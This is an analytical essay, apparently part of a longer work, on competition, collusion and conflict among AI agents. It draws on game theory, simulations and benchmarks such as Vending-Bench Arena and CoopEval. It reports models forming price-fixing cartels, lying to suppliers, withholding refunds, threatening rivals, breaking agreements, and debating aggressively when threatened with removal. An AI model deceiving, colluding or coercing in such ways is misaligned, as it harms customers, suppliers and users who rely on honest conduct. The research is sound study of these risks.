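The two rivals in the table grew stronger or weaker with each fight, but neither produced anything. Aggressors usually live among agents that do. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each interacting with its four nearest neighbours, to test whether fighters can last among producers.

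Two neighbouring cooperators earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns more than 1 and up to 2, depending on the run, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors earn nothing from each other. If either neighbour is a fighter, both stake part of their savings, and the winner takes the loser's stake. At the end of each round, every agent loses 10 per cent of its savings. Agents copy their neighbours' strategies, and are more likely to copy a neighbour that has more savings.

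Fighters create no wealth, so they depend on what cooperators produce. With an exponent of 0.45, they died out unless agents set aside at least about 40 per cent of their savings for contests. Above that level, fighters and cooperators coexisted and defectors disappeared, as long as the temptation to defect wasn't too high. When the temptation was low, the share of fighters peaked at more than 40 per cent of the population when agents staked about 80 per cent of their savings. At higher stakes, there were fewer fighters because defeats took so much of an agent's savings.

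Once the exponent rose above about 0.6, no fighters survived at any stake. A higher exponent makes contests more decisive, which favours the side that can spend more. Decisive contests therefore help aggressors only if they are richer than their victims, and in the simulation cooperators were on average richer than fighters. If a cooperator stakes 20 and a fighter stakes 5, for example, an exponent of 0.45 lets the fighter win 35 per cent of the time and gain an average of 3.7 per contest. With an exponent of 1 it breaks even, and with an exponent of 3 it wins only one contest in 65 and loses an average of 4.6. The fighters in the simulation had to do better than break even, because cooperators were also earning from one another.

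The fighters' success also depended on how much of their winnings they could keep. These results are for an exponent of 0.45:

| Savings lost each round | What happened to fighters |
|---|---|
| None | They took over in most cases where agents staked more than a quarter of their savings, and production stopped |
| 1% | They coexisted with cooperators over most of the tested range |
| 10% | They coexisted with cooperators if stakes were above about 40% |
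| 15% | They survived only at high stakes |
| 100% | They died out, because they had nothing to stake |

de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call the range in which fighters and cooperators coexist a narrow window. It is narrow in how decisive contests can be, but when agents lost only 1 per cent of their savings per round it covered most combinations of stake and temptation.

Within this range, aggression is stable and earns enough that others keep copying it. It also protects cooperation, as attacks protected the orchard. Cooperators survived alongside fighters when defecting against a cooperator earned as much as 1.8, well above the level at which defectors spread without fighters. But if savings never shrink, fighters can displace the cooperators whose work they live on, which makes their aggression both stable and collectively self-defeating.

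Limiting stakes would remove the condition. When a seller prices below cost to drive out a competitor, its stake is the reserve it uses up, so limiting such pricing would protect sellers with smaller reserves. Wiping out all savings after each round would also stop fighters, but would take away what cooperators had earned.

### When only rank counts

An agent can benefit from a fight that costs it money if the reward goes to whoever finishes ahead. In the late 1980s the economist Mark Schaffer showed that natural selection can favour this kind of spite in a small population. Selection favours agents that do better than the others, and when there are few others, harming just one of them can noticeably lower their average.

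Suppose that an agent in a group of *n* gives up *c* to make one rival lose *h*. The average of the others falls by *h*/(*n* − 1), so the agent improves its relative position if

*h*/(*n* − 1) > *c*.

In the earlier point-sharing example, an agent gives up one point to deny a peer six. This improves the agent's position in a group of up to six, leaves it unchanged in a group of seven, and worsens it in a larger group.

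A larger group offers less protection when an action hurts all rivals at once, as flooding a market does. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Own output | Rival's output | Price | Own profit | Rival's profit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
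| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | −9 |

When firms are rewarded for rank, aggression can be stable even if it earns them nothing. If both firms want profit, they settle at 4 units each. A firm that wants only to be ahead does best by producing 6, even though this cuts its own profit from 16 to 12 if the other stays at 4. If both produce 6, both earn nothing. Either could then earn 9 by cutting its output to 3, but it would fall 9 behind, so neither has a reason to cut.

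Firms don't have to care about rank to end up producing too much. If they occasionally try different output levels and copy whichever firm earned more, they will copy the one that overproduced.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models behave when only the winner survives. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would be removed from the platform, and that completing the task was their first priority.

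A separate language model scored the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, belittling rivals and flattery. The table shows this score and the answers' quality, measured by accuracy for the search questions and factual reliability for the other two tasks. In the last version, a neutral judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task | Quality: ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge | Competitive conduct: ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
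|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat changed the agents' conduct most on the two open-ended tasks, which had no correct answer to settle the argument. Boasting was the most common tactic, followed by inflammatory language and then belittling. Boasting harms a rival only if the evaluator believes it, so much of the increase in these tactics was a milder form of competition than sabotage. The prompt introduced the single winner and the threat of removal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

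The tactics made the answers less reliable, which hurt whoever needed them, but there is little sign that the tactics helped agents win. In another version, the agents voted for the worst proposal. The outcomes roughly matched the models' positions on a public ranking of general quality, which suggests that good answers affected the results more than tactics did. However, the agents used their votes to scapegoat opponents more often as the rounds went on.

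A fair judge still rewards rank but ties it more closely to good work. Using one reduced competitive behavior in all three tasks and made the open-ended answers more reliable. Accuracy on the search questions fell by half, possibly because the judge's comments discouraged guesses that might have been right. Removing the threat was better for quality in every task.

### Cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

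Vending-Bench Arena, the Andon Labs contest in which models run competing vending machines, has also rewarded agents according to their rank. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included the warning that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company.

A cartel is a poor way to climb such a ranking, because sellers who all keep to a higher price may all earn more without changing places. A seller gets ahead by persuading the others to raise their prices and then undercutting them. Reece recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in July 2026, after promising its rivals that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. The undercutting may have helped Sol win, but a single round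 is too little evidence to tell how much.

Earlier Claude models had a record of such conduct, some of which Anthropic described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's test results. The summary *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) lists price collusion, deception and false claims as consequences of a stronger drive to win. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors in the Arena into a price-fixing cartel. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels or used deception. One tactic among these models was to dictate a competitor's prices by controlling its supplies.

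Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic attributed the behaviour to business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer lied about refunds or used supplies as leverage, but it still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke price-fixing agreements. It warned one rival that the model and an ally had far deeper reserves, so the rival "would bleed out first". Reserves built from past profits can make such a threat credible without a price war.

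Some of the older behaviour returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This may be partly because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

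Some of Opus 4.6's deception clearly saved it money. It saved hundreds of dollars by withholding refunds, and it got a 40 per cent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In the single-player test, it finished with an average of $8,017, compared with the previous best of $5,478. These savings came at the expense of customers and suppliers, not rivals, and the refunds can explain only part of the improvement.

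The evidence that cartels and threats paid is much weaker:

| Model | Conduct in the Arena | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | fixed prices and threatened price wars | finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | was the only model to start a cartel in five runs | finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | refused every invitation to collude | finished ahead of Fable 5 |
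| GPT-5.6 Sol | proposed a price floor and then undercut it | finished first in one round |

A cartel can raise its members' profits while it lasts. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. On a drink bought for $1.50 and sold for $2, that would increase the margin from 50 cents to $1.18. But customers in the Arena nearly always chose the cheapest option, so a seller outside the cartel could take its members' customers by charging less. The model that started every cartel in the five June runs finished last.

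The decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 may not show that giving up aggression costs money, because Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, accepted much worse prices and often left its machine nearly empty. Less training against hostile agents might have made the model both less ruthless and easier to cheat.

Rewarding each agent for its own profit, without shutting down the others, would remove the reason to take a loss to harm a rival. Agents would still have a reason to fix prices, since a successful cartel raises profits. The change also would not stop an agent from deceiving suppliers, which Opus 4.6 did even when it had no competitors.

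### When users copy the most successful agents

The two firms that copied the higher earner drove their own profits to zero. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tests copying on a larger scale, with 512 simulated users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each had written 512 programs per attitude for each of these games:

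- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share.
- **Collective risk:** everyone gets 2 units if at least half the players contribute, but each contributor gives up 1.
- **Shared resource:** a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock, and an unrestrained one takes all of its share. What remains can grow back.

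In each generation, every user played four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones, and they could not communicate. Each user then compared scores with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude.

Users had only a mild preference for copying those with higher scores. A user with the lowest possible score had a 73 per cent chance of copying one with the highest, and a 50 per cent chance of copying one with an equal score. This preference was still enough to produce the selfish majorities mentioned earlier. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs, with welfare measured from 0 for the lowest possible total to 100 for the highest.

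| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65 | 89% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57 | 91% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91 | 81% | 15 |

A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24, so the 23 for collective risk is not a partial success. Never contributing scores above the minimum because the lowest possible total comes from falling one contributor short and wasting all the other contributions.

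The selfish programs took too much or contributed too little, but they did not attack anyone. Extortion could last between separate populations partly because extortioners never met one another, whereas the selfish programs met constantly and did badly, yet copying kept them dominant. Selfishness was stable and gave users an advantage over their more generous neighbours, but it was not profitable for the population.

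An individual loses less by being selfish in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. With the shared resource, one unrestrained player among 4 reduces a full stock to 84 per cent by the next round. One among 64 reduces it only to 99 per cent, so that player doubles its own harvest while barely reducing its later ones.

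The study suggests that group selection helped collective users in the small groups. If half the users are collective, an average of one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective. Such a group can do well enough for others to copy its members. A group of 64 has practically no chance of being entirely collective.

Lucky groupings probably don't explain the whole effect. In randomly formed groups of 4, a player that always contributes to the public good averages half a unit less per round than one that never does, however many contributors the population has. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should even out luck, barely changed the share of collective users, from 40, 18 and 56 per cent in the three games to 40, 19 and 54 per cent. The programs' ability to respond to others may matter more. One free-rider in a group of 4 can make the others stop contributing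 and so leave itself worse off, but in a group of 64 the others may not respond to a single defection.

The model also mattered. In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, 84 per cent of users ended up using Gemini, and about half of those used selfish programs. Welfare was still 91, because Gemini's selfish programs preserved the resource well in small groups. In groups of 64, Gemini's programs achieved only about half of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective.

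Weaker copying raised welfare, but not enough. When the researchers made users a quarter as sensitive to differences in score, welfare in groups of 64 rose from 4 to 19 in the public goods game and from 15 to 24 in the shared-resource game. When they made users four times as sensitive, it fell to 1 and 8, respectively. Smaller groups raised welfare much more, but a system's designer may be unable to divide a resource that thousands of agents share. The researchers also propose reputations, communication and limits on what agents can do, but did not test them.

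## Whether more capable agents would avoid wasteful conflict

The agents that sabotaged one another on a shared server or emptied a common reserve would often have done better by agreeing to stop. Perhaps they failed to agree only because they weren't capable enough. The argument that better agents would avoid such waste has four premises:

1. Fighting destroys value.
2. Some settlement is therefore better for both sides than a fight.
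3. Capable agents can find such a settlement.
4. They can make it hold.

If all four are true, wasteful conflict is a mistake that agents should make less often as they improve. But Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that capability alone may not prevent costly conflict, even between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with abilities as broad as a person's. They call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome.

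### Why some settlement beats a fight

The first two premises come from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight although both sides know that fighting is costly. In his model, two sides dispute something worth 1 in total that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the stronger side takes everything with probability *p*, and the two sides pay costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂. On average, a fight is worth

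- *p* − *c*₁ to the stronger side
- 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the weaker side.

Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the stronger side between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 1, the stronger side has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker one. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both, because they share the 0.2 that a fight would have destroyed. A split that is better for both exists however lopsided the contest is. A side with a 0.9 chance of winning expects 0.8 from a fight, so it would gain more from a settlement that gave it 0.9.

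The model assumes that each side bears its own losses from fighting and wants to avoid them. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI agent may be in a similar position if its user pays for the computing time it spends on sabotage and its instructions don't mention that expense. If each agent counts its own loss from a fight as only 0.01, the range of acceptable splits shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61, however much the users lose.

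Agents that care only about finishing ahead have nothing to bargain over, since one's gain in rank is the other's loss. Clifton and colleagues make the related point that a conflict that harms people might not harm the AI systems fighting it. The first two premises are sound for most other agents.

### What keeps rational sides from settling

Fearon considers three obstacles: private information, the inability to commit to an agreement, and stakes that the sides cannot divide. The table shows how some of them affect the example.

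| Situation | Least the stronger side accepts | Most the weaker side lets it have | Splits that prevent a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| The weaker side thinks its own chance of winning is 0.65, not 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | none |
| The stronger side wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if it strikes second | 0.65 | 0.55 | none |

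When two sides disagree about who would win a fight, there may be no split that both would accept. Fearon points out that rational sides could then compare what they know. But although each side wants to avoid a fight, it also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its chances of winning instead.

Suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether a fight would cost the weaker side 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.3. The weaker side would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost were 0.3. If the stronger side gets 0.5 from a fight, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, which is more than the certain 0.7. A rational stronger side would therefore demand 0.9 and risk a 40 per cent chance of a fight. Asking the weaker side about its cost would not help, because it would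 say 0.1 either way.

Fearon gives historical examples of both exaggeration and concealment. In July 1914, German leaders had expected some bluster from Russia, so its warnings that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia had little effect on them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, which would have reduced its chances.

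A commitment problem can cause a fight even when neither side is hiding anything. In the last row of the table, both sides know all the odds, and both would prefer a 0.6–0.4 split to a fight in which neither struck first. But each would do better by agreeing to the split and then attacking first, which is worth 0.65 to the stronger side and 0.45 to the weaker one. The threat of retaliation in later rounds doesn't deter a surprise attack that eliminates the victim. The agents on Anthropic's server faced this danger, since whichever revoked the others' access first could win outright. Mythos 5 still reached truces in nearly every run, so the danger makes settlement harder but doesn't rule it out.

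Changes in power over time create a similar problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, supposes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stake and that one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides are patient enough, the declining side prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a fight destroys a fifth of the stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to make the declining side better off fighting now. The declining side would accept a promise of fair treatment in future, but the rising side will have reason to break it once it is stronger. An AI agent whose rival was about to receive a much better model would be in the same position as the declining side.

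Some stakes are hard to divide, such as the program on Anthropic's server, which could end up in only one language. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the sides can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. He mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility alone never rules out a settlement. In the original example, a lottery that gives the stronger side a 60 per cent chance is worth 0.6 to that side and 0.4 to the other, while a fight is worth 0.5 and 0.3. The lottery can still fail if the loser refuses to hand over the prize, so this too is a commitment problem.

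### Whether capable agents find the settlement

The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models play four social dilemma games, with each model told to maximise its own points. When the models played each game once with nothing to support cooperation, they achieved only 7 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would have brought. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning were less cooperative, but in *CoopEval* the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games.

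One of the four games, the Traveler's Dilemma, shows how careful reasoning can lower everyone's payoff. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower price, with a $2 bonus for the player who named it and a $2 penalty for the other. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a player who undercuts to $4 gets $6. If each expects the other to name $4, naming $3 is better, and the same reasoning then leads from $3 to $2. Two players who both reason this way receive $2 each.

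The models may have defected even though they saw that both players would gain from cooperating. The games lasted a single round and gave players no way to enforce an agreement, so a model earned more by defecting.

Stag Hunt is a better test of whether agents can find a good outcome, because no player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues included it as a check, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to play the better equilibrium. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o, so its failure is evidence against assuming that newer models will solve even this simpler problem.

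Agents also have to coordinate when they share limited capacity and must not all use it at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied groups of three or four language-model agents that could not communicate. Each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. Agents that requested a unit scored +1 if total demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it didn't. These scores were reversed for agents that held back.

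The comparison between models used four agents and a capacity of two:

| How the four agents decided | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Each flips a fair coin | 31% |
| Each requests at random at the rate that is stable for self-interested agents (65%) | 57% |
| Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | 54% |
| Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson use a coin flip as their baseline and conclude that both groups of models did much worse. But the prompts told the agents to maximise their own score. Under these scoring rules, self-interested agents that choose independently settle at 57 per cent overload, where requesting and holding back score the same on average. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish but competent players, while the larger ones did worse.

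The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence about the effect of capability. As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned, which had large effects. With three agents and room for one, overload ranged from 25 per cent for cautious agents to 89 per cent for optimists.

Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 per cent figure. The paper places 19 of 20 large-model agents from the four-agent runs in a category whose members, on average, made requests that coincided with an overload in only 21 per cent of all rounds. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if these are the same runs, the average should have been at least three-quarters of 72.5 per cent, or about 54 per cent.

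Mori and Johnson's explanation is still plausible. Agents that draw the same conclusion from the same history often all request at once, which rarely happens when agents decide by separate coin flips. Three agents in the study requested a unit in every round and never got one, because every round was overloaded. Their constant requesting was individually self-defeating, since under the scoring rules each would have gained by holding back whenever the other requests alone exceeded capacity.

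A companion study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), varied scarcity and sophistication separately. Seven agents ran on small, old language models such as GPT-2 and competed for one to six units of capacity. The simplest agents made requests at random, at a rate equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. The most sophisticated used several models, adjusted their behaviour according to their scores, and in some versions formed groups.

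When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, diversity and learning increased overload compared with the random requesters. When there was room for more than half, diversity and learning reduced overload to almost nothing. This is because agents that learned tended to gather into opposing blocs, often two blocs of three with one agent left over. A bloc of three overloads a system with room for two but fits into one with room for five. In Johnson's example, seven electric cars should run identical cheap software if they share two charging points, and diverse models that learn if they share five.

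However, the simplest agents had a large advantage because Johnson gave them the right request rate from the start, while the others had to reach a good rate by adapting. With seven agents and one unit, the preset rate produces overload in 26 per cent of rounds, while the agents that formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent. The study therefore shows that learning can do worse than a good central rule, but it doesn't show that intelligence is harmful. Its agents also didn't reason about the game. They predicted the next number in a list of recent demand, and a formula turned that prediction into a chance of requesting.

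Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. With one unit available, agents of one type won in 84 per cent of rounds. But only 8.5 per cent of rounds avoided overload, so in at least 75 per cent of rounds these agents won by holding back while too many others tried to take the unit, which means most of their wins came from avoiding a loss rather than obtaining the unit.

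Groups of agents can also be wasteful without attacking each other, by being too cautious. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that agents left resources unused even though they shared evidence that more were available.

More capable models sometimes find better outcomes. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The task was easier than bargaining because the agents had no reason to mislead one another,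 yet most groups of the other models still failed.

It is therefore plausible that the best models can find a settlement, but this cannot be assumed of capable agents in general. Greater reasoning effort does not guarantee it either, since it helped only one of three model families preserve the energy reserve.

### Whether agents can make a settlement hold

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to support cooperation. In one condition, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In the reputation conditions, partners changed every round but players could see records of past play. In another condition, players could delegate their moves to a mediator, a published rule that chose moves based on how many players had delegated. In the contract condition, players could agree to payments between them for particular moves. The models proposed the mediators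 and contracts and voted on which to use.

The table shows the share of the gains from full cooperation that the models achieved. The last column gives simulated results for when users keep switching to the models that earn most.

| Support for cooperation | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
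| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts work because they change the payoffs. In CoopEval's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the other player with 2. Each player then earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

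The last column is the best evidence for optimism. With repetition, mediators or contracts, switching to the highest earners drove out the defectors. Without such support, it drove out the few cooperative agents, as copying did among the 512 simulated users in the earlier study. Repetition is the most encouraging because it needs no outside enforcer. The averages before switching are less certain, and the error margins for repetition and mediation overlap.

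Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. The models cooperated slightly less often when they had more information about their partners' histories, and they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Agents that deal with many strangers, as most would in an open market, may therefore find it much harder to sustain cooperation than two agents that meet repeatedly.

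Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and reputation with full records can all support cooperation among rational players. Where play is repeated, this requires a high enough chance of another round. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the experiment, the software carried out every contract and every mediator's decision, so the models had to agree on terms but never had to enforce them on a reluctant player. CoopEval thus shows that many models can use enforcement when someone provides it, but not whether agents could create it themselves.

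Agents might avoid wasteful conflict by reading each other's code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can inspect the opponent's program before moving. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable without repeated play or an enforcer.

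A single extra space would break a test for identical code, so agents need to judge what unfamiliar code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this ability by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. That is impressive for a model that is now old, but an error in one case out of eight is a lot if misplaced trust has severe consequences.

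In the same study, letting agents read each other's code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. Agents instructed to deceive scored little better than their opponents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in simulated evolution with that game, a population of deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of cooperative ones.

The study also assumed that each agent would run the code it showed. The behavior of an agent built on a language model depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a short program. Even if the agent showed its real code, its rival would need to know that the agent could not replace that code later.

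Code that shows how an agent will act may not show what it knows. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that research on transparent agents had neglected private information. They study agents that can make both their moves and their disclosures conditional. An agent could then reveal its true costs only to a rival that had bound itself not to exploit that information. This would address Fearon's problem of concealment if the agents could verify both the disclosure and the promise.

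Binding commitments can also do harm. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI might alter its own goals to make its promises believable, and that the same change could make its threats believable too. In the original example, suppose the stronger side binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.65. If the weaker side learns of this in time, it does best to concede. But if it has already bound itself to concede no more than 0.55, the two must fight, although both would have done better with any split from 0.5 to 0.7. Better tools for commitment could therefore cause fights if each side rushes to commit first.

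### Whether copies would cooperate

Agents that run on the same model might not need contracts or readable code to cooperate. If two copies reason alike, each can expect the other to choose as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players whose choices always match get either 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so both should cooperate.

Cooperation can be the better choice even if the copies sometimes act differently. Suppose that whichever move one copy makes, the other makes the same move with probability *q*. With the usual payoffs, cooperating yields an average of 3*q* and defecting yields an average of *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

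Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The copies' choices match because the copies have the same design, not because one choice causes the other. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed will conclude that defecting earns more whatever the copy does, while an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's may cooperate. Two copies can share either view, so their similarity alone doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

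Anthropic's experiments fit this analysis. The copies that all defected at once in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma made the same choice, but did worse than if they had all cooperated. The experiment shows that similar agents can fail to cooperate, but not how often, because Anthropic reports no numbers for it.

Matching behaviour had a very different result in a market. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight sellers bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this kind of game choose the cheapest seller, so a small price cut can capture the whole market. Sellers that keep undercutting one another push the price down to cost, where none makes a profit.

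Agents with a private channel avoided wasteful conflict by agreeing on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic treats the matching prices as collusion too, but they are weaker evidence of it than the agreed price floors, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when competition is fierce. Matching at 14 would suggest collusion and matching at 10.01 would suggest competition, but Anthropic doesn't give the price.

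Retaliation could explain the price floors whether or not the agents were similar. Suppose *n* sellers split the profit from a high price equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes all the profit once, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping to the agreement is more profitable if the discount factor is above 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Because prices are public, the others can respond to a price cut immediately. Similar reasoning may have helped the agents reach an agreement quickly, but sellers with entirely different designs would have had the same reason to keep it.

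For the sellers, the price floor was the kind of settlement Fearon's model predicts. It spared them a price war, and they shared the savings. But the savings came from buyers, who had no say in the agreement. In discussing their own results, Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn that tools that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. In the vending-machine contest, for example, a binding contract would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting the price floor it had proposed.

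Similarity is most harmful when agents need to do different things. Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma can succeed by making the same choice, but four copies sharing a resource with room for two cannot. If they all expect room, they overload the resource, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody uses it. Identical agents that share a resource need something to tell them apart, such as a queue number or separate random draws.

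### The weakest premise

An optimist can reply that capable agents could build enforcement themselves. They could place deposits with a third party, publish code that others can check, or split one large exchange into many small ones so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, partly agrees. Its *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that agents could avoid some kinds of conflict if they were good enough at making credible commitments and disclosing private information. CoopEval adds that, once such arrangements exist, competition between models can favour those that use them well.

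The same research group sees strategic pressure early in the development of competing AI systems as one barrier to avoiding conflict. Agents have to build a way to enforce agreements before they can rely on it, and until then each may gain by attacking first or committing to a threat. Power may also be shifting quickly, and Powell's model predicts that promises will fail under those conditions. Deposits and small exchanges work well for trade, but they offer little protection against a rival that can take control of the whole system in one move.

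If two sides cannot trust any agreement to last, learning more about each other may only confirm that they should fight. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually understands the other's abilities and determination well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

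The premise that agents can make a settlement hold is therefore the weakest of the four. Agents can improve at finding settlements by reasoning better and sharing what they know, as the Mythos 5 groups did. But whether a settlement holds depends largely on things an agent's intelligence doesn't control, such as whether the same partners will meet again, whether a surprise attack would be final, and whether anyone can enforce a promise. A less capable agent with an enforceable contract could be safer to deal with than a more capable one without such a contract. Greater capability may even make surprise attacks faster and more decisive.
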